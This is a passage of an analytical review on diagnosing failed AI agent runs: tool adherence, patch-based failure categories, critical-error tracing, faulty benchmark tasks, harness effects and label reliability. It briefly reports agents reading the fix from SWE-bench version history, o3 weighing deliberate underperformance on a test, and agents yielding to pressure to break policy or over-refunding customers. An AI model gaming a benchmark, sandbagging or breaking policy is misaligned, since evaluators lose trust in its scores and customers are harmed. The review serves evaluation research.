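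The gap is probably not due to chance. It was still 0.053 after adjustment for run length and 0.050 without the most influential task, and it was in the same direction in 56 of 70 tasks. It fell to 0.036 when Lee excluded tools specific to the task's subject, such as Notion tools in a Notion task, so part of the gap comes from whether the agent used an application that the task obviously called for. For DeepSeek's models, the gap was practically zero (0.004) in 54 pairs.

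### When the runs diverge

Lee also measured the gap at five points in the run, using 454 of the pairs:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | under 0.0001 |

Failed and successful runs show no statistically detectable difference in the first half. Lee infers that agents drift away from the canonical path gradually, and that a single early mistake doesn't decide the outcome. Agents seem to drift because one call to a tool outside the canonical set makes another more likely. After such a call, the chance that the next call is also outside the set rises by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

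The table doesn't show a gradual drift very clearly. The gaps at 50% and 75% are almost equal, although only one is statistically significant by the usual test, and a gap of that size may already exist after a quarter of the run. The gap more than doubles in the last quarter, when a successful agent saves its result and reports that it has finished. In a task about creating a GitHub milestone, for instance, the canonical set consists of one tool that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task done. An agent that gets stuck halfway can't have used the last two for their purpose. Adherence at the end of a run therefore partly measures whether the agent finished, which is close to measuring success.

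GLM-4.6 also went wrong early in a failed run of the milestone task. For five steps it made the same choices as in a run that completed the task in six. Then, about a sixth of the way through the failed run, it fetched a web page in the wrong format. It made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and never wrote the file.

Unusual calls tended to follow one another in both failed and successful runs. The chance of an unusual call was 24.7 points higher after another unusual call in failed runs, and 20.7 points higher in successful ones. One decision can also produce several unusual calls, as when an agent decides to consult five web pages and opens them in a row. Agents retried the same failed tool at similar rates in both groups, after about 47% of errors.

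### Does leaving the path cause the failure?

Lee calls the repeated runs a natural experiment and argues that differences in adherence cause differences in outcome. The model and the task are the same in each run, and Lee holds that chance decides which tools the model calls, independently of whether the run would otherwise succeed. As a check, Lee looked at runs that began with a less common first tool. They succeeded 51.3% of the time, so an unusual start did no visible harm.

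But besides the choice of tools, chance affects how an agent reads a table, which query it writes and what it assumes about the dates. Any of these can lead to both a failure and unusual tool calls. Suppose the sales agent misreads the refund column, gets totals that make no sense and searches the web for an explanation. The search lowers its adherence, but the misreading caused the failure, so the totals would still have been wrong if the harness had blocked the search.

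Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of the run could cause both high adherence and success. To show that adherence itself matters, a researcher would have to change the agent's tool calls and leave everything else alone. Lee proposes testing this by copying a run at the 75% mark, letting one copy continue and steering the other back towards the canonical tools.

The measure also doesn't capture what an agent does with its tools. An agent that calls exactly the right tools but forgets to convert cents to dollars fails with perfect adherence. If the only tool is a shell, every run has the same adherence. If a task has two good solutions, an agent that takes the less common one gets a lower score.

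The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the newest models it covers date from late 2025. It provides good evidence that successful runs on Toolathlon use a slightly more typical set of tools than failed runs do, but not that sticking to typical tools would make agents more reliable.

### An untested restart

The paper's abstract also describes a monitor that would check adherence after 75% of a run and restart the third of runs with the lowest adherence. Lee calculated that this would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. The calculation uses the statistical relationship between adherence and success, without any runs actually being restarted. It assumes that each restarted run would reach the adherence of the same model's successful runs.

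That assumption is generous, though Lee calls it conservative, because a restarted run may also fail. Across the 515 mixed pairs, 49.4% of runs succeeded. If restarted runs succeeded at that rate, the gain would be about 4.5 points instead of 8.8. Even at 8.8 points, restarting a third of the runs in 22.5% of the pairs would raise the overall pass rate on Toolathlon by only about 0.7 points. In practice, no one would know in advance which tasks have mixed results, so a monitor would also waste restarts on tasks the agent can't do. And it could work only on tasks that other models had already solved.

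Restarts could help some models more than others. Grok 4 Fast and o3 both passed about 19% of their runs, but Grok 4 Fast failed at least one run on 83% of the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 61.5% for o3.

Restarting can also save money by ending runs early when they seem likely to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system whose training included successful and failed runs of the same task. The system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flagged one in twenty runs that would have succeeded.

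### Comparing a coding run with the reference patch

Each coding task comes with a reference patch, the change that originally fixed the bug. This gives evaluators a more specific standard than a list of tools. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these patches to locate failures in 16,758 runs by seven models in up to three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which is all in Python, and PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages.

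Their method, TrajEval, first extracts the files and functions that the reference patch changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. It then calculates what share of these files the agent opened, what share of the functions it read and what share it edited. Each failed run goes into the first category that fits:

- **Search:** the agent opened fewer than half of the relevant files.
- **Read:** it found the files but saw fewer than half of the relevant functions.
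- **Edit target:** it saw the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
- **Edit quality:** it edited at least half of them, but the patch still failed.

The table shows how the failures of four models divide up in the harness SWE-Agent:

| Model and benchmark | Search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
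| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, PolyBench | 61.4% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PolyBench | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In 60% to 69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models found the right code but wrote a bad fix. This was true in both the SWE-Agent and OpenHands harnesses. On PolyBench, however, GPT-5 failed most often because it never read the relevant functions. Kim and colleagues conclude that finding the code is no longer the main obstacle for capable models, but their PolyBench results don't support this.

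Even on SWE-bench Verified, the figures somewhat overstate how often agents worked in the right place, because when a patch changes two functions, an agent that edits only one of them still counts as having reached the right code. Kim and colleagues examined SWE-Agent's 914 edit-quality failures and found that in 17.6% of them the agent had mainly changed the wrong function in the right file.

An agent can also fix a bug in a different place from the reference patch, but this seems uncommon. In 93.7% of 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful models changed exactly the same functions. Harder tasks, which fewer models solved, may allow more variety.

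The largest group among the 914 failures, at 39.7%, is what the paper calls coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress. In 29.1% of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived into the final patch. This thrashing accounts for 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, though thrashing itself lengthens a run. In another 10.6% of the 914 failures (97 runs), the agent made an edit close to the reference patch and later overwrote or spoiled it. That happened about equally often in short and long runs, so an overfull context doesn't explain it.

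Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per task and harness, so they couldn't compare a failed run with a successful one by the same agent. But some of the 97 runs allow a comparison on their own, because they contained a working solution before they failed. In five of them, the intermediate edit matched the reference patch exactly, so it was bound to pass the grader, and all five did when the researchers submitted them. Another 25 came close to the reference, but technical problems prevented a proper test.

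### Two failed repairs in Django

Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 each scored zero on a Django task. Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from checking the length of a text field that has no maximum length. At turn 34, it made exactly the same fix as the reference patch. Fourteen turns later, it made the fix again by replacing a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line that the field needed. Its final submission contained no working fix.

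GPT-5 had to correct the way Django interprets two-digit years. It found the right file, but its first edit inserted unrelated code for months and days, and its second left out the rule for choosing the century. Two more edits failed because the text they were supposed to replace was no longer there. GPT-5 then gave up on the file and changed an unrelated one.

The harness could have rescued Qwen3-32B's run by saving the version from turn 34 and submitting it at the end. That would not have helped GPT-5, which never had a working version to save. GPT-5 needed a better idea of the fix, and might have found one by rereading the file before each edit or by starting again. Kim and colleagues suggest periodically summarising the run for agents that thrash, but haven't tested this.

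Saving good versions is also harder in practice than in the study. Kim and colleagues recognise a good version by running the tests that grade the task. Those tests come with the reference patch, so an agent repairing a new bug would have to write its own. Checking every relevant edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

They did test one intervention on complete runs. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. Its pass rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a modest gain for perfect information about the files. This fits the finding that most of its failures on this benchmark happen later. A version that doesn't need the reference patch confirmed files that at least three of six other models had viewed. It raised the pass rate by three points to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost. Bjarnason and colleagues found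 at least that much variation between identical evaluations on this benchmark.

### Tracing an error to the end of the run

Most tasks outside programming have no reference patch to show where an agent should have been working. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) instead looks for the critical error in the record of the failed run. It defines this error as the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by a correct continuation, would have made the run succeed.

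Failed runs contain many errors, which makes the original cause of a failure hard to identify. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, 331 of them not critical. The agents later repaired 62% of these non-critical errors, and another 7% had no further effect. The remaining 31% persisted to the end of the run but were not the original cause of the failure.

TrajDebug uses a language model in three stages:

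1. The model goes through the run and notes every statement or action that conflicts with the task, with earlier evidence or with itself. It must quote both the mistake and the evidence against it.
2. It groups repetitions of the same mistake and checks whether the agent corrected it. It keeps mistakes that left a lasting effect, such as an irreversible change or a violated requirement, and those that took more than half of the run to correct.
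3. It chooses the mistake that best explains the failure. With strong evidence, it may also choose a step that the earlier stages missed.

In one example, Qwen3-Max served an airline customer who had $200 to spend on changes to a booking. Upgrading both flights to business class would have cost $408. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin for every flight in a booking. The booking system charged for business class on both flights, and the payment failed. The agent then tried other ways to pay before handing the customer over to a human.

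The agent was trying to pay for an upgrade the airline doesn't sell, so better payment instructions wouldn't have helped. A developer who read only the last twenty steps might still try improving those instructions, because the steps look like a payment problem. TrajDebug found nine mistakes in the run, kept four of them and chose step 25, as the human annotators did. It rejected an earlier error about a $30 insurance fee because correcting it would still have left the impossible upgrade.

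Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on 869 failed runs from seven sets of tasks. Human annotators labeled 486 of these runs, 400 from customer service and 86 from programming. TrajDebug identified the exact critical step in 34.1% of cases on average. The same model reached 25.7% when given the run and asked directly for the critical step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.3% that way. TrajDebug also used 40 times as many tokens as a direct question. When the researchers used about as many tokens on repeated direct questions and took a majority vote, accuracy rose only to 29.6%, so TrajDebug's advantage doesn't come just from extra computation.

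However, tracing errors explains only part of the result. In 197 of the model's 363 correct answers, the right step had dropped out before the final stage, and the model found it outside its own shortlist.

It can be uncertain which step made a run fail. The annotators agreed closely on the customer-service runs, but Qi and colleagues discarded 24 of the 110 programming runs because no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three language models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, three judge models from different developers gave the same answer on only 3 of 57 runs, and two human annotators agreed exactly on 15 of 30.

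A diagnosis can still be useful if it helps the agent succeed. Qi and colleagues had GLM-5.1 repeat its failed tasks with feedback on what had gone wrong. The published percentages imply that it had failed 57 of 264 tasks, and that the second attempt succeeded on this many of them:

| Source of the feedback | Tasks rescued, out of 57 |
| --- | --- |
| General reflection on the failed run | 20 |
| Direct question about the critical error | 24 |
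| TrajDebug | 28 |

The experiment has no group that retried without feedback. An inconsistent agent passes some tasks on a second attempt anyway, so the diagnosis may have caused far fewer than 28 passes. TrajDebug and the direct question differ by only four tasks.

A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers collected diagnoses of failures from a third of the tasks and gave them all to GLM-5.1 as advice for the other two thirds. The agent passed 148 of these 176 tasks with TrajDebug's advice, compared with 138 without advice and 140 with advice from either of the other methods. The ten extra passes could partly be luck, but they can't come from retrying failures, because the agent attempted all 176 tasks both with and without advice.

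## When the fault lies in the test, the harness or the reading of the trajectory

A failed run doesn't always mean the agent lacked an ability or failed to use it. The grader may reject correct work, the harness may hide information the model needed, or the model may refuse the task. Someone who reads the trajectory may also blame the wrong step.

A full agent log contains the trajectory, the harness settings and the grader's decision. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with published evaluation reports. They found three kinds of threat to the conclusions people draw from scores.

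Flaws in an evaluation make its score a poor measure of capability. Some agents on SWE-bench found the fix in the project's version history, which inflated their scores. Errors that lower scores are also common. In one cybersecurity evaluation, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

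A test result has limited external validity when the capability is real but doesn't carry over to practical work. For example, the evaluation organisation METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. A good score can also undermine safety evaluation by hiding harmful actions, such as refunding a customer more than twice the correct amount.

### Faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

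Kirgis and colleagues analyzed logs from 13 models' runs on the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and on which stronger agents did relatively badly. Two language models then read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. The researchers checked each task by hand.

A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, so an agent that followed its instructions failed. For example, the key required a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for changing a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

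The researchers excluded the 25 tasks without repairing them. Average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so they say the original benchmark understated agents' capability by nearly 50%.

The two averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with such a low score would have nearly doubled the average, even if the tasks were sound but very hard. The result therefore depends on the judgement that these tasks were faulty. That judgement is well supported, because a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of these 25. But 40.0% is the score on the remaining tasks, and the agents might have done better or worse on repaired versions of the excluded ones.

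Agents also failed often on the sound tasks, and the logs showed differences that pass^5 did not. In 13 of those tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### The same model in another harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026) distinguishes three procedures within a harness: building the context, carrying out actions and deciding when to stop. A mistake in any of them can cause a capable model to fail.

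Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, measured how much the choice of harness matters. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks. Each task has several separately scored parts, and an agent gets full credit only if it completes all of them without a serious safety violation. These are the full-credit rates for four models in four of the harnesses:

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Goose |
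| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 22.3% | 35.8% | 26.6% | 32.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.6% | 33.2% | 26.3% | 17.9% |

GLM-5.3 ranks last of these four models in Codex and first in OpenCode, and its two scores differ by 13.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B ranks first in Codex and last in Goose.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so some of these differences are due to chance. If GLM-5.3 had the same 29% chance of full credit on every task in all seven harnesses, we would expect a gap of about 7 points between its best and worst results. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the expected gap smaller. The 13.5-point difference is therefore probably mostly real, but some of the closer rankings in the table may be due to chance.

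Scores varied less across harnesses with partial credit included. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

The trajectories partly explain Qwen's result. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose, the model has to read text files through the shell. In 261 inspected runs in Goose, Qwen called tools that didn't exist 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models in Goose switched to the shell. Both the harness, which lacked a familiar tool, and the model, which didn't adapt, are therefore at fault.

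However, missing tools can't explain most of the gap, because the invalid calls occurred on only 33 tasks. Even if they had turned a perfect score into a zero on every one of those tasks, they would account for about 13 of the 39 points. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the required files.

The Nanobot harness provides a clearer case of a fault outside the model. To save space in the history, it sometimes replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had seen the result. This happened in 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one of them, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its solution until its 46th request. A reader who saw only the list of commands might call this a strategy breakdown, although the agent had a good reason to reread the code.

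GPT-5's scores on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also vary across harnesses, from 33.9% to 49.6%, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). But different teams submitted those results, so other settings may also have differed.

The model usually matters more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087. The gap between models is large partly because they include the very small GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by only 0.106, so the choice of harness can matter nearly as much as the choice among leading models.

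### How common are failures of execution?

Shi and colleagues also provide evidence against the view that capable agents fail mainly in execution. They examined 6,028 failed runs on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The runs came from the same three leading models, each in two harnesses, and a language model judge labelled what had gone wrong. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and harness:

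| Label | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong factual answer | The task calls for a short answer, and the agent's answer is wrong | 23–27% |
| Algorithmic bug | The approach is defensible, but the code has a specific defect | 15–23% |
| Hidden-test regression | The code passes the tests supplied with the task but fails the hidden ones | 5–10% |
| Environment block | Missing data, tools or network access stop the agent | 3–9% |
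| Silent deliverable | The agent treats the task as finished but delivers nothing | 1–7% |
| Syntax error | The code or file is malformed | About 1% |
| Six other labels combined | Timeouts, skipped checks, unexecuted plans and similar faults | 17–24% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the dominance of the first three labels to a capability gap in understanding tasks, domain knowledge and reasoning. Each model's failures received those labels about as often in one harness as in the other, which supports this interpretation. Environment blocks depended more on the harness. For GPT-5.4, they made up 3.5% of failures in Codex and 9.3% in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line.

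But restricting the audit to hard tasks may have left out many failures of execution. Suppose an agent always passes 40 of 100 tasks, passes each of another 40 with probability 0.7, and never passes the remaining 20. If it attempts each task once, it fails 32 on average, and 12 of those failures are on tasks it usually passes. An evaluator who keeps only tasks with at most six successes in 18 runs would exclude nearly all of those 12 failures. Shi and colleagues used this cutoff to choose candidate tasks for a new benchmark, Harbor-Index. Any selection that favours low pass rates has a similar effect.

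The number of "wrong factual answer" failures also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Only tasks with short answers can receive that label, and some of the benchmarks consist of knowledge questions that Shi and colleagues converted into agent tasks. A sample with more office work would contain fewer of these failures.

The labels also describe the faulty result better than its cause. An algorithmic bug may be an off-by-one error or a sum over the wrong column in an otherwise working approach. Without comparing repeated runs of each task, a reader can't tell from the label whether the agent lacked some knowledge or made an occasional mistake.

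The judge's instructions favoured the capability labels as well. The judge could mark a run as lacking verification only if no more specific label explained the failure, so a run in which the agent introduced a bug and never tested its code would be labelled as a bug. Even so, the judge used the verification label only about a tenth as often as the human annotators did. The shares in the table add up to between 79% and 86%, so 14% to 21% of failed runs received no label.

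Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. In one task, the grader accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points", although the instruction didn't specify a format. In several others, every combination of model and harness gave the same correct answer and failed because the answer key was wrong. The failure audit had no label for a faulty test, so the judge might have called such an answer a factual error.

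After removing or repairing the broken tasks, Shi and colleagues had 82 left for Harbor-Index. They sorted nine models' 1,259 failures on these tasks into 453 timeouts without an answer, 361 near misses and 445 fundamentally wrong answers. Timeouts are ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to do the task or may just need longer. On the same tasks, the timeout rate was 26% with the models' native harnesses and 42% with Terminus-2, so some of these timeouts came from the harness.

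Yao and colleagues found more evidence of poor execution in everyday office work, where agents often do the difficult part correctly but leave something out. Across 274 tasks, agents scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 51% of attempts but received full credit in only 26%. The most common error in the sampled trajectories was failure to verify the work. In one task on expense claims, 64 of 70 combinations of model and harness reached the right main decisions, but 21 of those 64 omitted a required policy reference.

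The frequency of execution failures therefore depends on which tasks an evaluator includes and how accurately someone can identify the failures in the logs.

### How reliable are the labels?

Two groups of human annotators labelled 182 failed runs for Shi and colleagues. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The judge model's agreement with the combined human labels had a kappa of 0.51. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

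κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of cases in which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two annotators each find a certain fault in 20% of runs. If they assigned the label at random at that rate, they would still agree on 68% of runs (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly because neither would mark the fault. A kappa of 0.66 then means that they agree on about 89% of runs, and each confirms about 73% of the faults the other finds. With a kappa of 0.51, they agree on 84% of runs, and each confirms only 61% of the faults the other finds. A judge with a kappa of 0.51 can show roughly which faults are common, but its diagnosis of an individual run needs checking.

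The six labels with their own rows in the table are more reliable than the overall figure suggests, with an average kappa of 0.61. But Shi and colleagues revised the label definitions 14 times using the same 182 runs, so agreement on new runs may be lower.

The judges in the airline study also made many mistakes. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but it also flagged 12 sound ones. Removing every task it flagged would have discarded a quarter of the benchmark without good reason.

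Giving a judge a list of possible labels can make it look more capable than it is. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had eight models diagnose 400 short, artificial agent traces. When the prompt listed nine possible diagnoses, including "no failure", the models chose the right one in 69% to 95% of cases. When they had to describe the problem in their own words, accuracy fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, and all eight scored between 54% and 62%.

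Part of the drop may come from translating the free descriptions back into labels, which the researchers estimate went wrong in 3% to 5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the traces and the correct labels, and nobody checked the labels by hand, so a high score may mean a model labels errors much as Claude does. The result is still a good reason to be careful with any fixed list of labels, because if the list has no entry for a faulty grader, the judge has to choose another explanation or none.

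Judges can also mistake an unusual solution for an error. The judge in the Harbor audit is given a reference solution, which helps it find real mistakes but may make a valid alternative look wrong. AgentLens had a similar problem with runs that solved a task in an unusual but sound way. Graders can make this mistake too. In a Harbor task to translate a program into Rust, the tests rejected correct, memory-safe code if its function signatures differed from the reference's.

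### Actions and reasons

A log is much better evidence of what an agent did than of why. It can show that a command failed and that the model received the error message and sent the same command again, but not whether the model understood the message.

Many logs include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, which can reveal things that a score cannot. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its score would have been the same if it had never considered it.

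But written reasoning is part of the model's output, and it may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of the computation that led to the action. If the sales agent writes "the amounts are in dollars", we know that it stated a false assumption, but not whether it would have recognised the mistake after looking at a few orders. To find out, an evaluator has to change something and run the agent again.

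### Diagnosing one failed task

Suppose the sales agent fails a version of its task in which /reports is read-only. The grader reports only that q2_sales.csv is missing. The agent may be unable to calculate the totals, may have had an unlucky run, or may not know how to deal with the folder. The harness or the grader could also be at fault. An invented series of tests narrows this down:

| Test | New runs | Passes | Gains support | Loses support |
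| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the task | 10 | 1 | A persistent obstacle | An isolated unlucky run |
| Make the folder writable | 10 | 9 | A problem with the folder | Inability to calculate the totals, or a faulty grader |
| Restore the read-only folder and tell the agent about it | 10 | 9 | Failure to discover the problem | Inability to restore write access |
| Use another harness, without the hint | 10 | 8 | A fault in the first harness | A general inability to adapt |
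| Read the logs | 0 | – | A hidden error message | A message that the model saw and ignored |

If the agent had passed seven of the ten repeats, inconsistency would have been the best explanation, and the evaluator might have stopped investigating. One pass in ten suggests that something affects nearly every run, though even ten failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 26%.

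The variant with a writable folder shows that the agent can calculate the totals and that the grader accepts a correct file. If the agent had failed this variant too, the evaluator would have needed to open the file before blaming the agent, to check whether the totals were wrong or the grader had rejected correct ones.

The agent succeeded after being told about the problem, so it probably didn't lack knowledge about permissions. As with AGNI's disclosed tasks, this success doesn't show why the agent failed to discover the problem alone. It might have ignored an error message or never received one.

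Changing the harness helps to separate these possibilities. Eight passes without a hint suggest that the model can discover the problem for itself and that something in the first harness hinders it. If the agent had failed nearly every run in the second harness too, the evidence would have favoured poor execution robustness.

The logs show that when a command fails, the first harness reports only that an error occurred, while the second also returns the words "permission denied". In the one successful repeat in the first harness, the agent checked the folder's permissions on its own initiative. A more careful agent would have done that every time, so this one is somewhat less robust than it could be, but most of its failures come from the missing message.

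The second harness may differ from the first in other ways, such as its prompt or time limit. To confirm the diagnosis, the evaluator should change only the error messages in the first harness and run the original task ten more times. If the agent passes about eight runs, the missing message explains the failures. If it still passes only one, the cause is another difference between the harnesses.

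The four tests took 40 runs on top of the original failure, and the confirmation brings the total to 51. Ten runs per test are enough here because the differences are large. If two conditions were equally good, the chance of seeing one pass out of ten in one and nine in the other would be about one in a thousand. A difference between four passes and seven could easily be luck, so detecting smaller effects would require many more runs.

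At 50 new runs per task, diagnosing 100 failed tasks would take 5,000 runs, so an evaluator should read some logs first. In this example, the first log would have shown an error without an explanation. The evaluator could then have gone straight to the corrected harness and tested the diagnosis with ten new runs instead of 50.
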